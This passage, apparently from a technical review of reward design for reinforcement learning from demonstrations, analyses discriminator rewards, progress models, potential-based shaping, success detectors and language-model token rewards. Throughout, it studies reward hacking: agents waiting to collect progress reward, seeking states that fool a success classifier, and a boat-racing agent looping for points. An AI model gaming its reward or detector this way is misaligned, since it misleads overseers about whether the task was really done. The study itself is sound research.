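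In practice the discriminator keeps learning, which limits this exploit. The more often the agent waits, the more examples of waiting carry the agent's label, and the lower D becomes for waiting. But the same mechanism also lowers the reward for useful discoveries, such as a shortcut the demonstrator never took, because the discriminator learns to classify them as the agent's.

The discriminator has no training examples of states that neither the demonstrator nor the agent has visited, so its output there depends on how the network happens to generalise. If the output for such a state is too high, a few visits by the agent usually correct it by adding examples with the agent's label, but no similar process corrects an output that is too low, because there are no demonstrations of that state.

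The sign of the reward causes a separate problem. Because log D is always negative, the agent can do better by ending the episode early. If the agent imitates perfectly, the discriminator can't tell it from the demonstrator, so D = 0.5 and log D is −0.69 at every step. In the corridor that needs twenty moves, the demonstrator's walk then has a discounted return of −6.09. If state 0 also had a trapdoor that ended the episode at once, falling through it would have a return of −4.61, even with the discriminator's output as low as D = 0.01. The agent would therefore prefer the trapdoor to the demonstrator's walk.

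The obvious alternative, −log(1 − D), is always positive and has the opposite effect. In state 3 of the short corridor, finishing gives a reward of 0.69 once. Waiting there forever gives a higher return if the discriminator assigns waiting at least a 7% chance of being the demonstrator's action. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that GAIL does not guarantee that the expert's trajectories are optimal under the discriminator's reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which also addresses this bias, notes that the learned reward may not correspond to any true reward, even though it is good enough for imitation.

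### Scores from progress models

Progress models, which Nie and colleagues used as a source of potentials, can also supply a reward directly. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one for robot manipulation. People marked key frames that divide each successful recording into subtasks. The researchers then sampled frames evenly within each subtask and numbered them in order, giving frame i of M a progress value of i/M.

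The model estimates how much the situation improved over a stretch of the attempt, rather than estimating this number directly. It receives the instruction, images of the start and the goal, and images from before and after the stretch. It expresses a step forward as a share of the progress still missing, and a step back as a share of the progress already made. In the corridor, where progress is s/4 in state s, going from state 2 to state 3 covers half of the missing progress, so the correct answer is 0.5. Going back from state 3 to state 2 loses a third of the progress made, so the correct answer is −0.33. The training set has 35 million such comparisons from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people's hands.

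These labels make sense only along a successful attempt. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dream2Reward* that a spilled liquid or an object pushed off the table matches no stage of a successful recording, so it has no correct progress value, but the model outputs a number anyway. The number is high if the failed scene resembles a late stage of the task, as when the gripper is just above a socket but the plug is on the floor.

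Experimenters usually freeze a progress model before the agent starts to learn. Unlike a discriminator, the model is therefore never trained on the agent's mistakes as counterexamples, so if it wrongly gives some behavior a high reward, it keeps doing so. Exploration makes this worse, because the agent tries many things that no demonstrator did and repeats those with a high reward.

Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard. Their model estimates progress once from the start image and once from the goal image, and they observed that the two estimates tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations. When the gap is large, they keep the previous progress value, which helps only if the two estimates make different errors.

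The size of these errors depends on the model and the test. Zhang and colleagues scored 400 attempts by a real robot, of which 234 succeeded and 166 failed. They measured how often a successful attempt received a higher average score than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Tan and colleagues' model scored 0.41, worse than guessing. Robometer, a progress model that also learned from comparisons between whole attempts, scored 0.93, so not all progress models have this weakness. Tan and colleagues had reported much better results for their own model, which correctly sorted 92.8% of 180 attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. They used several cameras and judged each attempt by its accumulated progress, including the level of progress at the end.

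### Paying for progress in the corridor

A perfect progress model can still produce a bad reward. In the corridor, suppose the agent receives the progress s/4 of the state it arrives in, at every step, on top of the success reward. Finishing directly returns

0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.75 + 0.729 × (1 + 1) = 2.77

An agent that walks to state 3 and waits there receives 0.75 at every further step, for a total of 6.78. The best policy is never to finish, although every progress value is correct.

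Multiplying the progress reward by a small enough weight can make finishing better than waiting. With γ = 0.9, the weight must be below 0.15. With γ = 0.99, future rewards for waiting are discounted less, so the weight must be below about 0.013. An engineer who does not know the returns in advance cannot calculate this limit, and a progress reward scaled down that far may be too weak to guide the agent.

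Adding a constant to every reward also changes the result unless all episodes have the same length. If the engineer subtracts 1 at each step, finishing has a return of −0.67 and waiting has a return of −3.23, so finishing is better again. But the trapdoor problem comes back, because each step now lowers the return.

The engineer can also reward the change in progress instead of its level. Each step to the right then earns 0.25, and waiting earns nothing. The return is 1.59 for finishing, including the success reward, and 0.68 for walking to state 3 and waiting there. This reward no longer favours waiting, but it is still not potential-based because it leaves out γ.

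### The semantic trap

Tan and colleagues argue that even this reward misleads the agent. They add up the discounted changes in progress over T steps and regroup the terms:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

Here Φ is the progress. They then let T grow without limit, so the last term disappears. The first term is the same for every policy, so only the middle sum depends on the policy. They argue that the agent then maximises progress accumulated over time, so it should reach a promising state quickly and stay there without completing the task. They call this the semantic trap.

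However, the last term disappears only if the episode never ends. If the agent completes the task at step T, the episode ends with a progress of 1 and the last term is γᵀ⁻¹, exactly what the agent would have collected in the middle sum by staying at full progress forever. In the corridor, an agent that finishes gets 0.13 from the middle sum and 0.73 from the last term. The total of 0.86 is more than the 0.68 for waiting in state 3, even before adding the success reward.

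In general, an agent that waits receives no further reward, because its progress does not change. If it can complete the task without losing progress on the way, it receives a positive reward for doing so. The agent therefore has no incentive to stop, and the derivation does not establish the stagnation that Tan and colleagues describe.

It does point to a smaller distortion. The undiscounted change in progress equals the potential-based reward plus an extra payment:

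Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra reward is small, but the agent gets it at every step it spends at high progress, so early progress adds more to the return than late progress. Suppose γ is 0.99 and one policy reaches a progress of 0.9 in its first step but never completes the task, for a return of 0.90. Another policy shows no progress for 99 steps, then reaches full progress and receives the success reward on step 100, for a return of 2 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.74. Maximizing return therefore favors the policy that always fails, although the success reward alone would give that policy a return of 0 and the other 0.37.

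A robot can face this choice when a plug is stuck at an angle and the robot has to pull back before trying again. Suppose its progress is 0.9, and it loses all of that by pulling back and regains it only with success. With γ = 0.98, the value Tan and colleagues used in their experiments on real robots, pulling back is worthwhile if the robot can finish within 40 steps, or within 6 if there is no success reward. The trap therefore exists in tasks where the agent must undo apparent progress, and it is much worse if the change in progress is the only reward, as in the derivation.

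### The potential-based remedy and its results

Tan and colleagues solve this by putting γ back, which makes the extra reward potential-based, and by adding the success reward. The policy that jumps to 0.9 and stops now gains 0.891 in the first step and loses 0.009 in every later step, for a discounted total of 0.

Their proof that this preserves the optimal policies again assumes that the episode never ends. If it ends in success, their formula gives the final state a potential close to 1, but exact invariance requires 0. The agent therefore receives an additional γᵀ. This is almost the same as raising the success reward from 1 to 1 + γ, which is harmless when success is the only way to end an episode. An episode that reaches a time limit still needs one of the corrections from the previous section. The following table compares the corridor's returns for all these rewards.

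| Added to the success reward | Finish directly | Wait in state 3 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0 |
| Progress at every step | 2.77 | 6.78 |
| Undiscounted change in progress | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| Potential-based, final potential 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Potential-based, final potential 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

On ten simulated tasks, agents with the potential-based reward succeeded in 81.0% of attempts, and agents with only the sparse reward succeeded in 79.9%. Agents with the potential-based reward took 395 episodes to reach 80% of their final success rate, compared with 560 for agents with only the sparse reward. Shaping improved learning speed more than final success, as it did in Suay and colleagues' work on Mario.

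On eight tasks with real robots, the difference in final success was much larger, 95.2% with shaping against 68.0% without, while the numbers of episodes were closer, 150 against 183. If the two rewards have the same best policy, the sparse agents had probably not reached it when training ended. Both sets of agents also replayed demonstrations, applied a behaviour-cloning loss and learned from human corrections, so the results show what shaping adds to demonstration replay but not whether it could replace it.

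Tan and colleagues also tested agents without policy-invariant shaping. Average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the agents stopped in states that were good enough to earn reward, as the semantic trap predicts. The explanation depends on which reward replaced the original. In the corridor, an agent would stagnate if it were rewarded at every step for its progress so far, but not if it were rewarded for changes in progress. If Tan's agents were rewarded only for changes in progress, errors in the model and the need to back out of failed insertions could have contributed to the stagnation.

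The progress model's accuracy also mattered. Before training an agent on a new task, Tan and colleagues adapt the model with one human demonstration. When they skipped this step, success fell to 63.2% because the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones. The reward's potential-based form did not prevent this drop, because it guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the agent learns it quickly.

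### A direct test of reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward that does not depend on how finished a scene looks. Their model, Dream2Reward, learns only from successful recordings. From the instruction and the last few images, it predicts how an internal representation of the scene would change over the next half second if the attempt were going well. The reward is high if the actual change has the same direction as the predicted one and a similar size, and negative if the scene moves the wrong way or hardly moves.

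In the corridor, a perfect version of this model would give a reward of 1 for going right and −1 for going left. Waiting would receive a reward of −0.3, the penalty for a change much smaller than the model predicted.

They compared this reward with Tan and colleagues' progress score in two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. They trained soft actor-critic from scratch for 300,000 steps with each reward, five times per task, and never gave the agents a success reward. Every 5,000 steps, they ran ten test episodes and recorded the model's reward and whether the task was complete.

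Agents trained with Dream2Reward came close to full success on both tasks, while those trained with the progress score solved neither. For the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 20% of test points with the highest model reward. At these points, the Dream2Reward agents closed the microwave in every episode, and the progress-score agents did so in 0.5% of episodes. Over the last quarter of training, the average model reward, rescaled from 0 to 1, differed from the success rate by 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for the progress score.

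The progress agents' rewards rose without the microwave closing, which is direct evidence of reward hacking. It does not show that Tan and colleagues' method fails, because the experiment used the progress score directly as the reward at every step, without putting it in potential form or adding a success reward. The corridor example suggests that this reward would be unsafe even with a perfect progress model. The experiment also used a single camera, which had made the progress model less accurate in Tan and colleagues' tests.

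Dream2Reward has no guarantee against reward hacking. In the corridor, moving right from state 2 earns 1 and moving back earns −1, so repeating this loop forever returns only 0.53, compared with 1.9 for finishing. But a robot arm can return by more than one path. If the model scored one of them as neutral, the arm could repeatedly earn the reward for moving forward, for a return of 5.26. Closing a drawer or a microwave offers little opportunity for such a loop, and two tasks are a small sample.

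Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that hacking requires interaction. For each of four real-robot tasks, they used the learned rewards to label a fixed set of 50 demonstrations and 50 attempts by an existing policy, then trained a critic on these data to guide that policy. The policy succeeded in 17% of 200 trials without guidance, 22.5% with the progress score, 28% with Robometer and 34.5% with Dream2Reward. The gap between Dream2Reward and Robometer could be due to chance. With the progress score, the policy did at least no worse than without guidance. An agent that learns from fixed data cannot explore and find new states in which the reward model is wrong.

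### Token probabilities as rewards

Language models offer a way to get a dense reward from demonstrations without training a separate reward model. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of one. Behaviour cloning on written answers, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible next token.

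Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose using the logarithm of this probability as a reward for each token. Their argument starts from an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. For such an agent, the optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state with the bonus included. Without discounting, Q(s, a) is the reward r(s, a) plus the value of the next state. Together these give

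log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with V as the potential and γ = 1. Li and colleagues conclude that the log-probability is a shaped version of the task reward and has the same optimal policies.

This result assumes no discounting and a value of 0 at the end of an answer. It also assumes that the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, as they do in text. The most important assumption is that the fine-tuned model is already optimal for the task reward plus the bonus for randomness.

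The equation holds for any fine-tuned model, good or bad, because one can always solve it for r. The resulting r is the reward for which that model would be optimal. It is the real task reward only if the demonstrators acted optimally for the task and the model copied them perfectly.

When we sum r over a whole answer, the values cancel, leaving the answer's log-probability under the imitation model plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So the more likely an answer is under the imitation model, the higher its total reward. If a common mistake has a probability of 10% and an unusual correct solution has a probability of 0.1%, their log-probabilities are −2.3 and −6.9, and the mistake gets the higher reward.

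This reward also doesn't give the model anything to improve by itself. If the agent keeps the bonus for randomness from the derivation, its best policy is the fine-tuned model it started from. Without the bonus, its best policy is to always write the most probable answer. This favours short answers, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −1.39, while twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each total −2.11, even though the model was far more certain of each of the twenty.

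Li and colleagues recognise the bias towards short answers and correct for it. The reward they actually use is

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

where π_half is the same model saved after half of the fine-tuning data. A token now earns reward if the second half of training made it more likely. This removes the automatic penalty for length, but also the direct connection with r, since the earlier model has an implied reward of its own and the formula subtracts it. The shaping argument no longer shows that the optimal policies are the same.

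In its place they prove a bound. If an update raises the total of r̂ by m, the total of r changes by at least

m − 2H × (largest error of r̂ on any token)

where H is the maximum length of the answer. They allowed up to 1,024 tokens, so an error of just 0.01 per token could turn any gain below about 20 into a loss. For long answers, the bound offers little protection unless the two rewards are almost identical.

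The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model on three sets of prompts. Models trained with r̂ won 55.2% to 66.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and the prompts. Models trained with the plain log-probability as the reward won 40.3% to 50.6%, and they won more than half in only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt set. The shaping argument covers the log-probability reward, which mostly made the models worse, but does not cover r̂, which improved them.

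Spreading the reward over the tokens did help. When Li and colleagues gave the same total reward at the end of each answer instead, the win rate was lower in all twelve cases. This supports dense rewards in general, but a judge's preference is not a success reward, so these results do not show whether the models became better at completing a task or only at writing answers the judge liked.

### How much there is to exploit

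In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe every added reward as a new opportunity for hacking. They consider sparse rewards harder to hack because an agent has fewer ways to influence them. Their example is a well-known boat-racing game in which the agent received points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled in a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

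This rule holds for most added rewards, but a correct potential is an exception in one important respect. For example, the corridor could have a side room off state 2 that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it cannot succeed. The progress model wrongly gives this room a progress of 0.95, as if the task were almost complete.

With demonstration replay alone, the model's mistake has no effect, because no reward depends on the model. The agent may enter the room while exploring, but it gets no reward there, and the recorded success keeps the value of going right from state 2 at 0.9. A misleading recording can still distort the agent's estimates, as in the locked-door example, but it does not give the agent a new source of reward.

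With progress as a potential, entering the room gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.355, about twice the 0.175 for going right, so the agent is likely to go in. Once inside, it loses 0.095 at every step, and these losses eventually outweigh the reward for entering. Finishing remains the best policy by the same margin as before, but the agent has to experience the losses before it learns to avoid the room. With γ = 0.99 it loses only 0.0095 per step, so learning this can take a long time, and an agent that stops training early may still prefer the room.

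If the engineer uses the progress itself as the reward at every step, the room is worth 9.5 from state 2, while finishing is worth 2.55 including the success reward. More training makes the problem worse, because an agent that has not yet found the room may finish the task, while a better learner will find the room and stay there. Rewarding the undiscounted change in progress is safer in this example, since it gives 0.45 for entering the room and 1.38 for finishing, but it is not guaranteed to be safe in general.

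A discriminator would be less likely to keep paying for the room, because it would learn from the agent's visits.

Some researchers try to reduce hacking by changing how the learner combines dense rewards. Cheng and colleagues, as reported by Yang and colleagues, studied models that score each step of a language model's reasoning and found that adding up the scores is a main cause of hacking. They instead define the value of a step as the lowest score that follows. In state 3 of the original corridor, waiting would then be worth 0.75 however long it lasted, while finishing would be worth at least 1. The agent could no longer make up for an unfinished task by collecting many moderate scores, but it would still favor the side room if the model scored that room above the finished task.

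## When the success signal is wrong or itself learned

Demonstration replay and potential-based shaping can both preserve the best policy for the success reward the learner receives. That reward depends on a success detector, which may be a person with a button, a hand-written rule or a trained model, and the detector can be wrong. Neither method protects against its errors, because both treat a false success exactly like a real one.

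Suppose the corridor has an alcove off state 1, which the agent can enter with a fourth action, and the detector misclassifies the alcove as state 4. Entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can reach the alcove in two steps for a return of 0.9, compared with 0.729 for walking to the real goal.

With demonstration replay, the recording keeps the value of going right from state 1 at 0.81, which is still correct. But entering the alcove is worth 1, so an agent that has learned this prefers the alcove. With the demonstration's return as Φ, shaping lowers both returns by 0.729, to 0.171 for the alcove and 0 for the goal, so the alcove's return is still higher by the same amount.

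The demonstration can at most delay the discovery of the alcove. An agent that replays the demonstration and acts at random 10% of the time tries the alcove about once in 40 visits to state 1. A shaped learner whose value estimates start at zero finds it within a few visits, because going right from state 1 has a shaped value of 0, which is no better than the untried alcove's starting value.

A false success that takes longer to reach than the real one may do no lasting harm. If the alcove were five steps away, it would return 0.656, which is still less than the goal returns. But suppose the last step of the real task works only 80% of the time and a failure ends the episode. The goal then returns 0.583, and the alcove again has the higher return. Detector errors are therefore more likely to mislead the agent on difficult tasks than on easy ones.

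### How robots get the signal

The SERL package supports several kinds of success detector. For the circuit-board task, Luo and colleagues wrote the success rule by hand, using the position of the robot arm. This rule assumes that the gripper holds the connector rigidly, so the robot could still earn the reward if the connector slipped. For most tasks, the robot has to judge success from images. This requires a success classifier, a model trained to decide from observations whether the task is complete.

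Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used such classifiers in a successor system called HIL-SERL. For each task, a person steers the robot with hand controls to collect about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which takes around five minutes and corresponds to about ten attempts of ten seconds each. If the classifier accepts failures or rejects successes, the experimenters may collect more examples of those cases. The finished classifier is generally more than 95% accurate on its evaluation data, and it supplies the sparse reward during training.

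An accuracy of 95% is less impressive than it seems, because with five negative examples for every positive one, a classifier that always answered "no" would reach 83%. The classifier also judges every step, which means about 120 images in a ten-second attempt, based on the figures above. If it wrongly accepted 1% of images at random, a failed attempt would have a 70% chance of earning at least one false success. Real errors cluster in particular scenes instead of occurring at random. This helps early in training, when the agent seldom reaches those scenes, but later the agent can learn to seek them out.

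HIL-SERL's results suggest that its classifiers were good enough. The system trains with RLPD, keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in a separate buffer, and lets a person take over the robot during training to correct it. It stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. All twelve trained policies succeeded in 100 of 100 trials, on tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. Imitation baselines averaged 49.7%. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt.

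The paper defines success physically, such as a memory card sitting fully in its slot, and a computer booted after the robot had assembled parts of its motherboard. Agents that had only learned to fool their classifiers would have failed these checks. But a person supervised the training and could interrupt bad behaviour, so the results do not show how the classifiers would perform with an unsupervised agent. The person's corrections mattered a great deal. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success was 48% for the memory card, 0% for assembling a car dashboard and 100% for flipping the object.

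Human help can also distort the value estimates. Luo and colleagues warn that if a person repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task for the robot, the learner overestimates how well it is doing. In grasping tasks, they also subtracted a small penalty for gripper actions from the success reward. HIL-SERL remains a point of comparison for newer methods such as *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also starts each task from 20 successful demonstrations.

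### When demonstrations teach the detector

In HIL-SERL, a person operating the robot provides both the demonstrations in the replay buffer and the positive examples that show what success looks like. A replay method of this kind keeps the success reward unchanged during training, but the reward is partly learned from demonstrations.

The classifier may rely on any feature that the positive examples share. If the gripper is low over the slot in every successful image, and no negative example shows it there without a memory card, the classifier can fit the training data without detecting the card. An agent could then get the reward by moving an empty gripper to that position. A few negative examples of this behaviour would help, but the experimenter has to think of it or notice the agent doing it.

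SERL offers an automatic remedy called VICE, which adds every state the agent visits to the classifier's training data as a negative example. In the corridor, the alcove would get only negative labels, so its estimated probability of success would fall towards 0. State 4 would also get negative labels from the agent's visits, but it would keep its positive ones. If positive and negative labels were equally common for state 4, its estimate would settle at 0.5, well above the alcove's.

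This works only if the classifier can tell the two places apart. If both look the same on camera, they share their positive and negative labels, and more training cannot separate them. As in GAIL, the reward also changes as the agent improves, because real successes also receive negative labels.

### A vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can judge success without training on examples of the task. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that such models are better suited to judging whether a task is complete than to estimating how far along it is. Their method, VLMeg (October 2026), queries the model at most once per episode, with a yes-or-no question.

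VLMeg first adapts a video generator to the task with three to five expert videos. At the start of each episode, the generator takes the real first image and produces a video of the task going well. The late frames of this video show what success should look like from that starting position. VLMeg uses a small image encoder to compare every observation with these frames. If the similarity never reaches 0.95, the episode gets a success reward of 0 and VLMeg does not query the vision-language model. Otherwise, VLMeg sends the model the most similar observation, the first image, the last generated frame and a description of the task. The model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiments, outputs 1 or 0.

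Liu and colleagues motivate this gate with a test on images of a faucet. The model judged all 20 images correctly when it also saw reference images of the start and the completed task, but only 42% without them. The failures in this set were hard cases, in which the arm was in the expert's final position but had not moved the faucet. On another 20 images, in which the arm was far from the expert's position, the model recognised 20% of successes and 80% of failures. It therefore answered "yes" equally often to both, so its answers did not help to tell them apart. These sets are very small, but they show why it matters which image the model sees.

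The gate makes the detector favour successes that resemble the expert's. An agent that closes the faucet but leaves the arm in an unusual position may never pass the similarity threshold, in which case it receives no reward for its success.

The binary verdict is also only part of the agent's reward. At every step of the episode, VLMeg adds 10 times the verdict to a dense reward for following the generated video. When the experimenters removed the verdict, agents could earn a high reward by copying the arm's motion without moving the object. The verdict's weight also needs tuning. Lowering it from 10 to 1 led to poor learning on one of two tasks, probably because agents could again earn enough by copying the motion, while raising it to 50 made learning unstable on the other.

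When all episodes have the same length, adding the verdict to every step also removes the incentive to finish quickly. If success ended the episode, the agent would have an incentive to delay. In the corridor, a verdict of 1 on each step would give a direct walk a return of 3.44, while an agent that waited ten steps first would get 7.71.

Liu and colleagues compared VLMeg with five learned rewards on 12 tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, without using the simulator's own reward. The baselines included Robometer and two versions of Tan and colleagues' progress model. Agents learned best with VLMeg on all 12 tasks, although several baselines did fairly well on easy ones such as closing a drawer. Training took 6.6 hours, compared with 5.5 for the progress model. On three tasks with a real arm, VLMeg supplied the success reward for HIL-SERL in place of a person pressing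 a key, and success rose steadily as human interventions declined. Robo-Reward, a model that grades whole attempts, had trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes, and its agent did not improve reliably.

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of asking a yes-or-no question, because VLMeg's agents also received dense guidance from the generated video. Without that guidance, the sparse verdict was not enough for efficient learning. For four of the five baselines, the experimenters also gave every step of an episode the same score, so they did not test Tan and colleagues' model in the potential-based form its designers recommend. Removing parts of VLMeg gave clearer evidence. Judging the last frame of every episode instead of a selected one required more calls to the model, gave less accurate verdicts and led to lower success rates. A smaller open model with 8 billion parameters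 also did much worse than GPT-5.5.

### Success probabilities learned from outcomes

A dense reward can also come from the success signal itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, a different group from Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti, trained a model called eVTA₀ on a robot policy's own attempts. At each moment t, it estimates the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given what has happened so far:

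p(t) = P(success | observations up to t)

These probabilities must be consistent over time, so p(t) equals the average of p(t+1) over everything that might happen next. Suppose the current policy moves from state 2 of the corridor to state 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise enters the side room it can never leave. If it succeeds from state 3 with probability 0.9, its probability of success from state 2 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72.

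The model's training target for the last moment of an attempt is the attempt's outcome, 1 or 0. For any earlier moment, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes after seeing one more observation. Using the final outcome as the target for every moment would also be correct on average, but much noisier. In a comparison on LIBERO, a model trained that way predicted the final outcome slightly better but was far worse at following the course of an attempt.

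This makes the dense signal depend on outcomes. A success-probability model trained on attempts that ended in the side room learns to rate that room near 0, whereas the progress model gave it 0.95. In the locked-door example, the estimate for state 3 also falls to 0, however closely the agent follows the expert's path. But the outcomes still come from a detector. If the detector counts reaching the alcove as success, the model learns to predict certain success there, and the error spreads to its estimates for earlier states.

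The reward at each step is p(t) − 1, a penalty equal to the estimated probability of failure. Wu and colleagues subtract 1 to avoid rewarding delay. This reward is not potential-based shaping, and it can leave the agent with no incentive to finish. If the policy that supplied the training data always succeeded from state 3, p is 1 there, and a different policy can wait there forever without a penalty. Using p as a potential alongside the success reward would avoid this, since each step spent waiting there would then give a reward of −0.1.

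Retraining the model on new attempts also helps, because p falls once waiting leads to failures. Wu and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, picking up a carrot from a moving conveyor and stacking shuttlecocks. Over two rounds, successes rose from 32 to 42 out of 50 trials on the first task and from 30 to 43 on the second. Training only once on the same amount of data led to 36 and 39 successes, and the differences from the two-round results are small enough to be due to chance.

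In simulation, eVTA₀ was especially good at recognising failure. On 400 LIBERO attempts, its scores ranked successes above failures with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for a version of Robometer adapted to the same tasks. Robometer followed the course of successful demonstrations more closely, at 0.98 against 0.84 for eVTA₀. The test somewhat favoured eVTA₀, because it was trained on attempts from the same kind of policy that produced the test attempts.

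Wu and colleagues then used the rewards to further train a robot policy over 6,400 episodes. With eVTA₀, success rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across LIBERO's four groups of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, success rose by 10.8 points with eVTA₀ but fell by 1.4 with the binary success reward and by 13.8 with Robometer. The 1.4-point fall could be due to chance, given 500 test attempts, so the binary reward probably had little effect over this many episodes.

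"Demonstration-free" describes only how the reward model learns. The starting policies had trained on demonstrations, 40 for LIBERO and 20 or 60 for the real tasks, and without them there might have been no successes to learn from. Wu and colleagues also used resemblance to label failures, giving higher labels to those that looked more like the policy's successful attempts instead of labelling them all 0. An attempt that stopped in state 3 could therefore receive credit for almost finishing. This may help the agent learn, but it means the estimate is no longer strictly a probability of success.

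### Auditing verdicts and scores

One argument for a binary detector is that people can check its output more easily than a score for every step. They can compare each "yes" with the object on the table. A progress score of 0.6 is much harder to check, especially for a failed attempt. There is also less to check, because VLMeg produces at most one verdict per episode, each based on a single image. An engineer who inspects 300 randomly chosen acceptances and finds none false can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all acceptances are false.

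Such an audit covers only the behaviour the engineer sampled. As the agent changes, it may find an alcove that earlier versions never visited, so the engineer has to keep checking recent attempts. An engineer who checks only the attempts the detector accepted will also miss any successes it rejected. If the engineer looks at the same camera image as the detector, both may overlook the same thing. Booting the assembled computer was a better check because it did not depend on the image.

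None of these papers measures how much work it takes to audit either kind of signal. HIL-SERL shows that experimenters can find and correct classifier errors with modest effort, at least on short tasks under supervision. VLMeg's small image sets show that a detector's binary output can still be useless when the detector is given the wrong image.

Some scores can also be audited. If eVTA₀ gives many moments a score of 0.7, about 70% of those attempts should succeed, provided that the policy has not changed and the training labels are true outcomes. An ordinary progress score is not a prediction of the success rate, so it cannot be checked this way. An audit requires an output that later events can confirm or refute, and a binary verdict is the simplest case.

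The detector still deserves more careful checking than a potential, because its errors can change the best policy.

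## Sample efficiency in experiments

Even a correct success reward is of little use if the agent needs an impractical number of attempts to learn from it. Sample efficiency is how much interaction with the environment a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Experimenters count the steps to a fixed success rate, compare success rates after a fixed number of steps, or take the area under the learning curve, which reflects average performance over training. These measures can rank agents differently. An agent that quickly reaches 60% success and stays there has a higher success rate than a slow learner that ends at 100% if training stops early, but a lower one if training continues.

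A fair comparison between replay and shaping gives both agents the same demonstrations, success reward and learner, and puts equal effort into tuning both methods. If the demonstrations differ, the experiment measures the value of the demonstrations rather than how best to use them. Using the same learner includes using the same number of updates per step, which mattered a great deal for RLPD. Equal tuning is the hardest condition to check, because the learning curve of the final run leaves out earlier work such as a week of robot time spent adjusting a shaping reward.

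Demonstrations also require interaction with the environment, though usually not much. The demonstration in the corridor takes four steps, while an agent acting at random needs about thirty episodes to reach its first success.

### DDPGfD: replay against a hand-made reward

In 2017, Vecerik and colleagues compared demonstrations with a shaped reward on tasks in which a robot arm inserts one object into another. Their algorithm, DDPGfD, is based on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. DDPGfD places the demonstrations in the replay buffer before training and never deletes any transition.

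DDPGfD uses prioritised replay. Each transition has a priority

p = δ² + λ|∇ₐQ|² + ε + ε_D

where δ is the error in the transition's last value update, and the second term reflects how strongly the transition affects the actor. The small constant ε gives every transition some chance of selection, and ε_D is a bonus for demonstrations only. The probability of drawing a transition is proportional to p raised to the power 0.3.

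This exponent makes the bonus much weaker. Suppose the four steps of the corridor demonstration have a priority of 1, and the agent's 996 failed steps have a priority of 0.001. Each demonstrated step is then about 8 times as likely to be drawn as a failed one, rather than 1,000 times, and the demonstration's share of the draws rises from 0.4% to about 3%. DDPGfD also divides the weight of each update by the transition's relative chance of selection. A demonstrated step therefore counts for about an eighth as much per draw as a failed one, and the average update is the same as under uniform sampling. The bonus puts demonstrations into more batches without giving them extra weight in the value estimates, so a misleading recording distorts them less than it would if demonstrations made up a fixed half of each batch.

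Three further changes help the agent learn more from its data. The critic trains on a mixture of one-step and n-step targets, the agent makes 40 updates per environment step, and a penalty on large network weights keeps the final performance stable. In the experiments, making up to 20 updates per step did not reduce how much the agent learned from each update. Vecerik and colleagues chose 40 as a compromise between speed and stability.

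The experiments used four simulated tasks: putting a peg in a hole, a hard drive in a computer case, a flexible two-pronged clip in its housing, and a plug on the end of a cable in a socket. For each task, a person guided a real arm through 100 demonstrations, which the simulated arm copied. Each demonstration lasted about 25 steps, or 5 seconds, and all 100 took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time.

The sparse reward was 10 when the plug came within a small distance of its goal, which also ended the episode. The shaped reward had one part for moving the plug to the opening and another for pushing it in. Vecerik and colleagues say that the weights of these two parts needed very careful tuning. They first tried a reward based on the straight-line distance to the goal, but DDPG quickly settled on a position just outside the socket, where the plug was close to the goal, and never explored the opening.

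The experiment tested both rewards with and without demonstrations, in 64 trials. DDPGfD beat DDPG on every task, even when DDPG had the shaped reward. It also learned more reliably and usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning did poorly on all four tasks. The graphs show the shaped reward each agent collected, whichever reward it had trained on. This measure should favour agents trained on the shaped reward, which makes DDPGfD's result with the sparse reward more convincing.

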